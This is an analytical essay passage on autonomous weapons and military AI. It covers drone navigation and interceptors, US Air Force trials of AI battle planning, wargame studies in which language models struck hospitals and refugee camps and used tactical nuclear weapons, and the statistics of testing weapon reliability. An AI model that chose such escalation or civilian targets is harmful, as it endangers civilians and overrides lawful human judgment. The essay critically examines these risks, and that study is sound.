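Reports of autonomy also often concern navigation. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that in October 2026 Russia's Geran drones, its version of the Iranian Shahed, were navigating by comparing the ground below with stored map images. The drone uses this comparison to work out its position, not to choose a target. American Tomahawk missiles used a similar method in the 1980s.

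On 2 December 2026 a drone attack on Kyiv killed at least nine people. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that the city had blocked satellite navigation and radio control, and that drones with autonomous guidance were now hitting it practically "at random", according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. Some Russian designs can also search for and select targets, and Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, cites an analyst who thinks Russia is flying by day to calibrate such systems on a populated city. The daytime flights may have another explanation, because cameras used only to navigate by the ground also work better in daylight. Strikes that look random could come from drones that select targets badly or from drones that don't select targets at all.

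### Interceptors and turrets

Delegating an attack to software is easier to defend when the target is another drone. Ukraine began deploying human-piloted interceptor drones in August 2025, and by June 2026 software was handling parts of the chase. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Varenikova, 2026) reports that AI-driven systems had by then destroyed dozens of Russian drones. That is very few compared with the thousands that Russia can launch in a month. According to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, both sides have interceptors that lock on to a target and pursue it, and Ukraine also has automatic gun turrets such as Sky Sentinel.

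The difference in what an error costs can be put in a formula. Let F be the harm from hitting the wrong object, M the harm from letting a real target go, and p the probability that the target is real. Firing does less expected harm than holding back when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If shooting down a friendly drone is a tenth as bad as letting a Shahed through, a turret should fire at anything more than 9 per cent likely to be a Shahed. If hitting a family's car is ten times as bad as missing a military truck, an attack drone should strike only when the target is at least 91 per cent likely to be a military truck. At 80 per cent, the turret should fire and the attack drone should not. The turret's calculation changes when a crewed aircraft enters the area, as the Patriot shootings showed, and falling wreckage and stray bullets can kill people even when the target is correct.

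Faster drones also add pressure to automate interception. Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 uses speed and altitude to evade cheap interceptors, according to Altman (2026), in *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving*. Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, reports that Ukraine was stopping just over half of the jet drones by late September. That figure doesn't measure how well autonomous interceptors work, because missiles and other defences can also bring down jet drones.

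### Should a drone that loses its operator abort?

One side of this argument holds that a drone that loses its link should turn away, climb to regain the signal or dive into empty ground. The duty described earlier requires calling off an attack if the target proves to be civilian, and nobody can do that without a link. A bus may pull up beside the vehicle, or a soldier may drop his rifle and raise his hands, and software tracking a patch of pixels will not respond to either. Kramer reports that the Red Cross and other groups want people to keep a role in interpreting the law of war.

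Militaries object that requiring drones to abort when they lose the link would reward jamming. Suppose a guided drone hits 70 per cent of the time and jammers cut the link in 60 per cent of attacks. If every jammed drone aborts, hits fall from 70 to 28 per hundred drones. The attacker then needs two and a half times as many drones, and perhaps more soldiers, for the same result, and the enemy can reduce hits further by buying more jammers. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents the wider dilemma for a country under attack as one between survival and ethics. Fibre-optic drones weaken the military objection because jamming cannot cut their link to the pilot, but the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag.

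Whether an abort rule is justified depends largely on how often a pilot would have used those last seconds to stop. In 1,000 attacks with the same invented rates, the rule gives up 420 hits. If pilots with a working link break off one attack in 200 because of something they see after the lock, a pilot would have prevented about two of those 420 hits. In a town where pilots break off one attack in ten, a pilot would have prevented 42. The rule would then be hard to justify against armour in an empty field and much easier among houses. Both armies record video from many attacks in which the link held, so they could count how often their own pilots turned away.

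## Trials of AI that proposes courses of action to commanders

A course of action is a plan for a mission, such as taking a bridge by Friday. It covers which units move when, what they attack on the way, how they get fuel and what they do if the enemy arrives first. Guidance software in a drone follows one vehicle for a few seconds, but a course of action can contain dozens of targeting decisions, and a commander who approves it in a hurry may approve all of them at once.

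Staff officers usually prepare several plans for the commander to choose from. According to War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, a planning team includes specialists in operations, intelligence, logistics and communications. They analyse the mission, develop courses of action, compare them and recommend one. Software can help at every step. A language model can summarise orders from higher command and draft new ones. A planning program can calculate routes and timings and try thousands of combinations of aircraft and weapons.

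Colonel Ryan Bell, who commands a brigade of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division, used AI for much of this work but not to develop the plans. His brigade took its own language-model tools to a large exercise in Louisiana in April 2026. In Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), he said that such models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", though he thought they could test plans that people had written. The tools helped the brigade take less than half an hour to send out a warning order, an early notice that lets units start preparing. Battalions finished their orders 72 hours ahead, which gave them time to rehearse.

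### The Las Vegas experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI on the step that Bell left to people. In its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, programmers spend two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the goal is for AI to draft plans as a staff officer would, but not to order attacks as a commander would.

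In the first trial, in April 2025, four companies and an Air Force team built tools that suggest what to do about an object, such as attacking or resupplying it. Battle managers worked through one scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision time with the tools fell to a seventh of the time without them, and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions as people alone. Everyone did the unaided run first, so practice may explain some of the gain.

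Six companies and a military team took part in the second trial, in July 2025, on matching weapons to targets. People produced three options in 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. That is about 400 times as many options per minute, but in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, reported a sixteen-fold increase in speed.

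By September the software was building whole courses of action, including escorts, refuelling and routes. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the Air Force judged 48 per cent of people's plans "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97 per cent of the best tool's.

In May 2026 a larger trial, called MASH, linked tools from different companies so that each worked on the previous one's output. A captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task said that they finished five or six with the software. The Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* appeared. The latest DASH took place that July and included scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, published by the U.S. Air Force. The article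 gives neither times nor quality scores.

| Trial | Task | People alone | With software | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Suggest what to do about an object | Not given | Decisions seven times faster | Software errors on a par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Software errors on a par with people's |
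| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build whole courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 48% viable for people, 97% for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 50 to 60 minutes per task | Five or six tasks in that time | Not given |
| DASH, July 2026 | Suggest actions and build courses of action | Not given | Not given | Not given |

### What the 97 per cent measures

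Some of the fast plans in the second trial would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude said the software might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) notes that people need more expertise to correct such subtle errors than to correct blatant ones. People also make unworkable plans, and the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, puts the software's accuracy on a par with theirs.

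The number of plans makes checking harder. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One tool in the trial gave valid recommendations about 70 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 90 of the 300 would be faulty, and an officer who spent a minute on each solution would need five hours per problem. Battle managers instead chose from a ranked list, so the software did most of the sifting.

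The third trial's result looks much better, though its 97 per cent is the score of the best of several tools, and selecting the top score tends to overstate a tool's true rate. If seven tools all had a true rate of 85 per cent and assessors scored 30 plans from each, luck would raise the top score to about 93 per cent on average. Luck of that size can't explain the 49-point gap between the best tool and the people in this trial, so the tool very probably did outperform them.

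Those people were at a disadvantage, however. Ohlund told Breaking Defense, in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), that the organisers deliberately set problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The participants had about 20 pages to read beforehand and worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. The company behind the best tool had adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. A fairer comparison would give experienced planners a familiar problem and give the software the unaltered briefing.

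The Air Force scored the plans itself. Its public accounts don't give the scoring criteria or reveal whether the assessors knew which plans came from a machine. They also compare people's plans with the software's raw output, so they don't show how many of the plans officers chose with the software's help were viable. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes the people who used the tools at MASH as "expert evaluators", with the developers sitting directly behind them. This arrangement is good for improving a tool, but grades from independent assessors would be more trustworthy.

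The trials also did not closely resemble combat. The organisers put people under time pressure, but the simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff announced closed airfields and delays manually. This limitation matters because cloud was what made the plan bad in the general's example. The viability score also reflects an assessor's opinion of a plan rather than its performance against an enemy. Bell's exercise was more realistic in that respect, since a live opposing force attacked his brigade, but people rather than AI had written the plan.

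Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme. If software completed each step correctly 97 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 13 right 67 per cent of the time (0.97¹³). Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

### Language models with a list of targets

A plan can be tactically valid and still unlawful. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had language models play governments in an air war to see whether they would make unlawful choices. In each simulation, one model played all six unnamed countries for 14 turns. On each turn, a country could take three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Five of the 30 were strikes on plainly civilian places: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious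 gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, split equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. All three models chose civilian targets. The reported breach rates range from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent, which would be 5 and 20 of a model's 30 simulations. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini averaged 0.90.

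A simulation allowed up to 252 actions (6 × 14 × 3). If the countries used them all, Llama picked a civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, about 1.4 per cent of the time, whereas a model choosing at random would have done so one time in six. The models therefore mostly avoided such targets, but proposing to bomb one in every 70 suggestions would be unacceptable from a staff officer.

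The models' choices also grew more harmful as the crises went on. Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use target a fixed death toll, averaged from three historical attacks: 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station, 210 for a hospital. The average toll per strike rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Because each target type had a fixed toll, the rise means the models moved towards deadlier types of target.

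The hospital on the list was labelled as a hospital, but a school at Minab was recorded as a military site. A model that never chose a civilian target in this test could therefore still recommend the Minab strike. The three models are also old now, and military versions may behave differently.

### Nuclear crises and deadlines

Drinkall adapted the simulation from a 2024 study by Rivera and co-authors, which found that several language models tended to escalate conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested later models in more elaborate games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, against each other and copies of themselves. On every turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action that did not have to match it. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

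Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game had replaced its choice with a more extreme one, as it occasionally did to simulate accidents.

This study's figure of 95 per cent is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as raising alert levels. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to threats, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) applies it to the use of nuclear weapons. Actual use was also common. Each model took a side 14 times, so the three percentages imply that 32 of the 42 sides used nuclear weapons. At least one side must therefore have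 used them in 16 or more of the 21 games.

For a planning staff, the effect of deadlines may matter more than the totals. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Against other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline but six of its eight games with one. An officer who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it overly cautious. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

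A recommended plan should take account of a deadline, because a deadline changes the problem, but it should not change because two paragraphs of the briefing were swapped. Payne cites an experiment by Lamparth and co-authors (2024) in which language models in a US-China crisis scenario were more aggressive than national security experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. A staff could test for this sensitivity by rewriting a briefing several times without altering any facts and counting how often the recommended plan changes.

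Neither Drinkall nor Payne had people play the same games, so their results don't show that officers would have done better. All the models Payne tested now have successors, and the percentages may not hold for them. Payne has put the code online, so an armed force could rerun the games with whatever model it plans to use.

### Who chose the options?

Eight of the options in Payne's games conceded something to the other side, but no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. The models were playing leaders, not advising them, but an adviser with the same tendency might offer a president three levels of force and no compromise. The president could study all three carefully and pick the mildest without noticing that a compromise was missing.

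A commander can lose control of military plans even while personally approving every one. Ohlund told Henley that he wants computers to consider every possible action and present commanders with the "highest quality menu of decisions". To build that menu, software has to rank plans using a rule for weighing one aim against another. For example, hypothetical software might score each plan by taking its chance of success in percentage points and subtracting the expected civilian deaths multiplied by a weight w, then show the commander the three plans with the highest scores.

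| Plan | Chance of success | Expected civilian deaths | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 12 | 78 | 54 |
| B | 85% | 9 | 76 | 58 |
| C | 80% | 6 | 74 | 62 |
| D | 70% | 1 | 69 | 67 |
| E | 60% | 0 | 60 | 60 |

If w is 1, the commander sees plans A, B and C. A cautious commander picks C and accepts six expected deaths, without learning that D would reduce them to one. If w is 3, the commander sees D, C and E. All five plans are viable, so even an officer who catches every error would find nothing wrong with either list. Whoever set w, perhaps a programmer months earlier, made much of the decision.

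The display can narrow the choice further. *Stop Saying "AI"* warns that decision-support systems can undermine judgment through framing, which is how a choice's presentation influences the person making it. Hill and Gerras expect hard-pressed officers to switch from detailed views to summaries to save time. In the example, a summary might show the chance of success but not the deaths.

Human staffs also filter options, because they rarely have time to work out more than a few plans and habit limits which ones they think of. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a space system might do the job without endangering the aircraft. The trial made him consider space, naval and cyber options. Commanders have therefore never seen the full range of options, and software may well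 show them more of it.

Staff officers filtered commanders' options before software did, but the two kinds of filter differ. A commander can ask a staff officer what the team rejected and why, and learns over time which officers are cautious. Separate staffs also have different habits, whereas an army might install the same ranking software in every headquarters, and then all of them could miss the same option. But software can store every rejected plan, and an officer can rerun the ranking with a different weight in seconds.

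Commanders could use that advantage by asking for the leading plan under several different weights, and for the option of waiting. An army could also measure how often good plans fail to reach the screen. Experienced planners would write their own plans before seeing the software's list, and assessors would choose the best plan from both sources without knowing where each came from. If the software's list contains that plan in a share m of problems, and the commander recognises it with probability c when it is there, then

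chance of choosing the best plan from the list = m × c

If the AI's list of plans includes the best one only 70 per cent of the time, even a commander with perfect judgment who chooses from the list will pick the best plan only 70 per cent of the time. The published DASH results give the share of listed plans that were valid, but not how often the list included the best plan.

Officers of one brigade wrote for West Point's Modern War Institute that AI "took a back seat" while their staff developed courses of action. The brigade's executive officer then had an AI tool write awkward questions about the plan to take to a planning meeting. One was what would happen to the supporting fire if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. The tool might miss an important question, but it could not exclude a course of action from those the commander considered.

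## How much testing would justify delegating an engagement decision

If people catch only some of a machine's mistakes, an army might drop human approval once tests have shown that the machine's error rate without it is low enough. Showing this is close to ordinary engineering for a gun that shoots at missiles. It is much harder for a machine that has to tell a military lorry from a civilian one, because somebody must decide what rate is low enough and then collect enough evidence that the machine achieves it.

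### Better than people, or below a fixed limit

A machine could qualify by making fewer errors than trained people under the same conditions, or by keeping its error rate below a limit set in advance. Comparing it with people is appealing because it would replace them, but armed forces know little about how often their own people are wrong. The West Point cadets recognised 77 per cent of aircraft in untimed practice, and the Pentagon's analysts identified 84 per cent of objects in the test that Maven did badly on, though neither group was deciding whether to fire.

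Records of friendly fire don't show how often human crews wrongly decide to fire. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 per cent. That share is high partly because Iraqi forces killed so few Americans, and nobody counted the times a crew correctly held fire.

An army could measure its people by giving crews and the machine the same simulated encounters. If the crews are wrong at rate p₁ and the machine at rate p₂, the number of trials each side needs is about

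7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With error rates of 10 and 5 per cent, each side needs about 430 trials, which a few dozen officers could do in a week. With rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, each side needs about 47,000.

Making fewer errors per decision than people is also a weak standard if the machine decides far more often than they did. A crew that makes ten decisions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong will average one error every hundred days. A machine that is wrong half as often but makes 1,000 decisions a day will average one error every two days.

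Civilian engineers usually work to fixed limits. American aviation, for example, aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). The designers of the Ship Self-Defense System also limited false engagements per hour. A fixed limit can cap the total harm, which requiring a machine to outperform people can't, but it may also exclude a machine that would have done better than the tired crew it was meant to replace. For an engagement decision, it seems reasonable to require that the machine beat trained people in the same encounters and that its expected number of wrong attacks over a whole campaign stay below a stated figure.

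### The rule of three

Suppose a machine has a failure rate of p per decision. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p with 95 per cent confidence, testers need a run so long that a machine that bad would complete it only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So

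p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column of the table shows how many trials the testers need if the machine fails once during testing.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Very short test runs show almost nothing. In Ukraine's September trial, a drone hit the vehicle on all three attempts, but that result establishes with 95 per cent confidence only that its miss rate is below 63 per cent. Calculating this limit from so few trials requires the exact formula.

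Good machines will also often fail the test. A machine that fails once in 30,000 decisions has a third of the failure rate allowed by a limit of one in 10,000, yet it would complete 30,000 trials without a failure only 37 per cent of the time. To pass 95 per cent of the time, it would need a failure rate nearly 60 times lower than the limit. Manufacturers will therefore want to repeat the test, and the assessment must account for every attempt. A machine with a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once if it can take the whole test ten times.

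For the most demanding uses, testing would take impractically long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers flight software that may fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Observing one failure would take 1.1 million years on average with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, reaches a similar conclusion about driverless cars. American drivers were killing about 1.1 people per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would need to drive some 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Kalra and Paddock estimate that hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, would be needed, and conclude that test-driving alone cannot show that the cars are safe.

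An engagement decision is easier to test than either. Butler and Finelli's flight software has to respond correctly ten times a second. They calculate that if a system received only one input a day, and testers could check each in a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 months instead of over a million years. A weapon may make only a few decisions a day, and one in 10,000 is a far looser limit than one in a billion. Testing the software on 30,000 recorded encounters, at a tenth of a second each, would take 50 minutes.

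Most of the work lies in collecting the encounters. They have to be independent, and 30,000 pictures of the same 100 vehicles are not. If m is the number of pictures of each vehicle and ρ is the correlation between results on pictures of the same one, then n pictures are worth roughly

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With 300 pictures of each vehicle and a correlation of 0.5, 30,000 pictures are worth about 200. AI failures do cluster in this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 performed on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task it always passes would add nothing to the evidence.

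Assessors also have to know the right answer to every trial. If they mislabel one object in 1,000, a perfect machine will seem to fail about 30 times in 30,000 trials. Such errors are common even in well-known tests of AI. Rabanser and colleagues used a set of 50 simulated airline enquiries, but had to discard 24 because earlier researchers had found mistakes in them.

### What a tester believes beforehand

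The rule of three ignores everything except the trials, and engineers disagree about whether that is sensible. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that the reliability people demand of critical software often lies near or beyond what anyone can achieve or demonstrate. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that have a scientific justification "relatively modest". A short calculation supports this view. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the test, then after n clean trials the chance that the next n will also be clean is

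(n + 1) ÷ (2n + 1)

or about a half. A weapon with 1,000 clean trials behind it would thus have an even chance of at least one failure in its next 1,000 engagements.

Weapon developers do not start from such ignorance, however. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message that a researcher posted to a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025, makes this objection to Kalra and Paddock. It argues that developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so the useful question is how much test driving adds to the confidence they already had. The researcher also concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a safe record depends heavily on confidence before it.

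The conclusion testers can draw from clean trials depends on how likely they thought a fault was beforehand. Suppose a weapon either has a hidden fault that makes it fail once in 1,000 decisions or has no serious fault and fails once in a million. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester who initially put the chance of the fault at 50 per cent should lower it to about 5 per cent, and one who started at 10 per cent should lower it to about 0.6 per cent. The initial estimate needs a basis, such as a design review or a proof that the code follows its rules. Engineers have much less to review in software that learned to recognise targets from examples, so they have to rely more on the trials.

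### When half the alarms are false

A weapon that seldom misjudges harmless objects can still make a large share of its attacks on them if it encounters few enemies, as Patriot's record in Iraq showed. Suppose a system correctly identifies 99 per cent of hostile objects and 99 per cent of harmless ones, and 1 per cent of the objects it examines are hostile. Out of 10,000 objects, 100 are hostile, and the system raises the alarm for 99 of them. It also raises the alarm for 1 per cent of the 9,900 harmless objects, which is another 99, so half its alarms are false.

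In general, if b is the share of objects that are hostile, d the chance of an alarm when an object is hostile and f the chance of one when it is harmless, then

share of alarms that are correct = bd ÷ (bd + (1 − b)f)

The table uses the same system throughout and changes only what it is looking at.

| Share of objects that are hostile | Correct alarms per 10,000 objects | False alarms per 10,000 objects | Share of alarms that are correct |
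|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |
| 10% | 990 | 90 | 92% |
| 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |

If 1 per cent of objects are hostile and a commander wants 95 per cent of alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate f has to fall to about one in 1,900. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 5,700 trials on harmless objects without a false alarm. Weapons trials tend to contain many targets instead. Ukraine's September trial had no civilian vehicles, so it gives no evidence about how often the drones would attack a bus.

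Suppose 1 per cent of objects are hostile and a sensor classifies objects correctly 99 per cent of the time. Half of its alarms will be correct. If a second, independent sensor is equally accurate and both must agree before an alarm is raised, 99 per cent of alarms will be correct.

### Why a clean record misleads in war

All these sums assume that the trials resemble the war. Distribution shift breaks that assumption, as it did for Patriot in 2003, and even a small amount can matter more than everything the testers measured. Suppose a weapon fails once in 10,000 decisions under the conditions of the trials. On the battlefield, 5 per cent of its decisions come in conditions that nobody tested, such as smoke or snow, and there it fails once in 100. Its overall failure rate is

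0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0006

or six times the limit. Doubling the number of trials would tighten the estimate for the familiar 95 per cent and leave the larger part of the risk exactly where it was.

An enemy makes this worse by looking for untested conditions. The rule of three assumes that failures occur at random across trials. Someone who captures a drone can run its software on thousands of pictures of decoys and camouflage until one causes an error, then paint that pattern on every vehicle. An error that would occur once in 10,000 encounters with ordinary traffic would then occur in nearly every encounter. Driverless cars have no comparable problem, because other road users rarely study a car's software to make it crash.

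Software updates raise a different difficulty, because test results from before a code change or another round of training describe the old version of the weapon. Updates often improve the software. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. But each repair fixed only the fault that testers had just found. By extrapolation, Butler and Finelli estimate that finding the last fault that kept this program from meeting aviation standards would take 340,000 years. An army that updates its drones every two weeks to keep up with enemy jamming would have to repeat its 30,000 trials every two weeks. It can rerun old recordings automatically, which is worthwhile, but they contain only tricks that the enemy has already used.

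Armed forces buy weapons by the thousand, and every copy runs the same software. If each of 1,000 drones has a one in 10,000 chance of attacking the wrong object in a given battle, the expected number of wrong attacks is 0.1. If the drones fail independently, a battle will almost never have more than two wrong attacks. If they all fail together, because their software misclassifies one kind of agricultural machine as a rocket launcher, all 1,000 will attack the wrong object in one battle in 10,000. The average is the same in both cases, so testing one drone at a time can't show which kind of failure to expect.

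Buying software from several suppliers may not prevent common-mode failure, because programmers tend to make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 separately written versions of one program each received a million inputs. On average a version failed on seven inputs in 10,000, and different versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three versions vote once a second and each fails once in a million runs. The chance that the majority is wrong at some point in an hour is about one in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as one in 100 if they don't. Target recognisers from different companies may well have learned from overlapping collections of pictures, which would also make them more likely to fail together.

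### Capability scores measure something else

A commander can't safely infer that AI has become reliable from how fast it has improved, because published scores mostly describe what a model can do on a good attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

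Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gives four right answers in a row only 89 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so its scores overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

For weapons, the kind of mistake is more worrying than the number. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions about pictures that people can easily answer, also found consistent weaknesses. These tests used general-purpose models, and a recogniser built only for armoured vehicles may identify them better. But Maven already contains a general-purpose model, so the results have some relevance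 to targeting.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of progress. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in the time it would take a human expert, at which the model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. It is an impressive figure, but no army would field a gun that worked half the time. The formula that METR (2026) uses to calculate the horizon at a higher success rate p is

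h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose, for illustration, that the 80 per cent horizon is a fifth of the 50 per cent one, which fixes β at about 0.86. A model with a 27-hour horizon then succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of 5.4 hours, 99 per cent of the time on tasks of about 8 minutes, and 99.99 per cent of the time on tasks of about 2 seconds.

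The last two figures extrapolate the formula well beyond its data. METR says that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace to the others, so the 8-minute figure may soon rise. The tasks also come mainly from software work, so they provide little evidence of how well a system would recognise a lorry.

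The choice of reliability standard can change how fast models appear to improve, as well as how capable they appear. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* used METR's data to find the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the people METR hired. The length of those tasks doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months over the same period when the standard was a fixed 50 per cent success rate. People also fail more often on long tasks, so a machine can be more reliable than they are and still be far from dependable.

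Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability directly. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times, then rewording the instructions, changing data formats and making some of the models' tools fail. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period. The models performed well when tools failed but less well when instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones.

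Their score for consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A model that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model performs well, but consistent failures are easier for testers to find. If a weapon always mistakes a certain tractor for a tank, testers can discover this by showing it the tractor once, but they might miss the fault if it occurs on only one approach in 50.

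### Confidence, refusal and unfamiliar objects

Researchers have tried to make up for imperfect machines by having them signal when they are likely to be wrong. A system is calibrated if it is right 80 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent confidence. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. But calibration isn't enough, because a model that is right on 80 per cent of tasks and reports 80 per cent confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, yet gives an officer no help in deciding which answers to doubt. That takes discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination improved on the simulated airline enquiries but not on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks, where some of the newest models were worse at it than older ones.

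How much a weapon gains by declining to decide uncertain cases depends on discrimination, which is how well its confidence scores separate its errors from its correct judgments. Suppose a system judges 1,000 objects, gets 50 wrong, and passes the 200 it is least sure about to a person. If its confidence scores are good, those 200 might contain 40 of the errors, leaving 10 among the other 800, or 1.25 per cent. If the scores are worthless, the 200 would contain only 10 errors, and 5 per cent of the remaining 800 would still be wrong. The reviewer also receives the hardest cases, often with little time to judge them. A drone without a radio link can't pass cases to anyone, and for a ship's gun, declining to fire at a missile is itself a decision, since the missile may then sink the ship.

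Confidence scores can also fail when they matter most, because the system learned them under peacetime conditions too. Some researchers therefore build a separate detector for inputs unlike anything in the training data. An early test of this idea failed. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles, and the models then rated pictures of house numbers as more typical than the training photographs. Later methods handle that case, but an enemy's decoy is meant to look familiar, so a detector has no basis for flagging it. A detector also would not have flagged an ordinary building at Minab with a military label.

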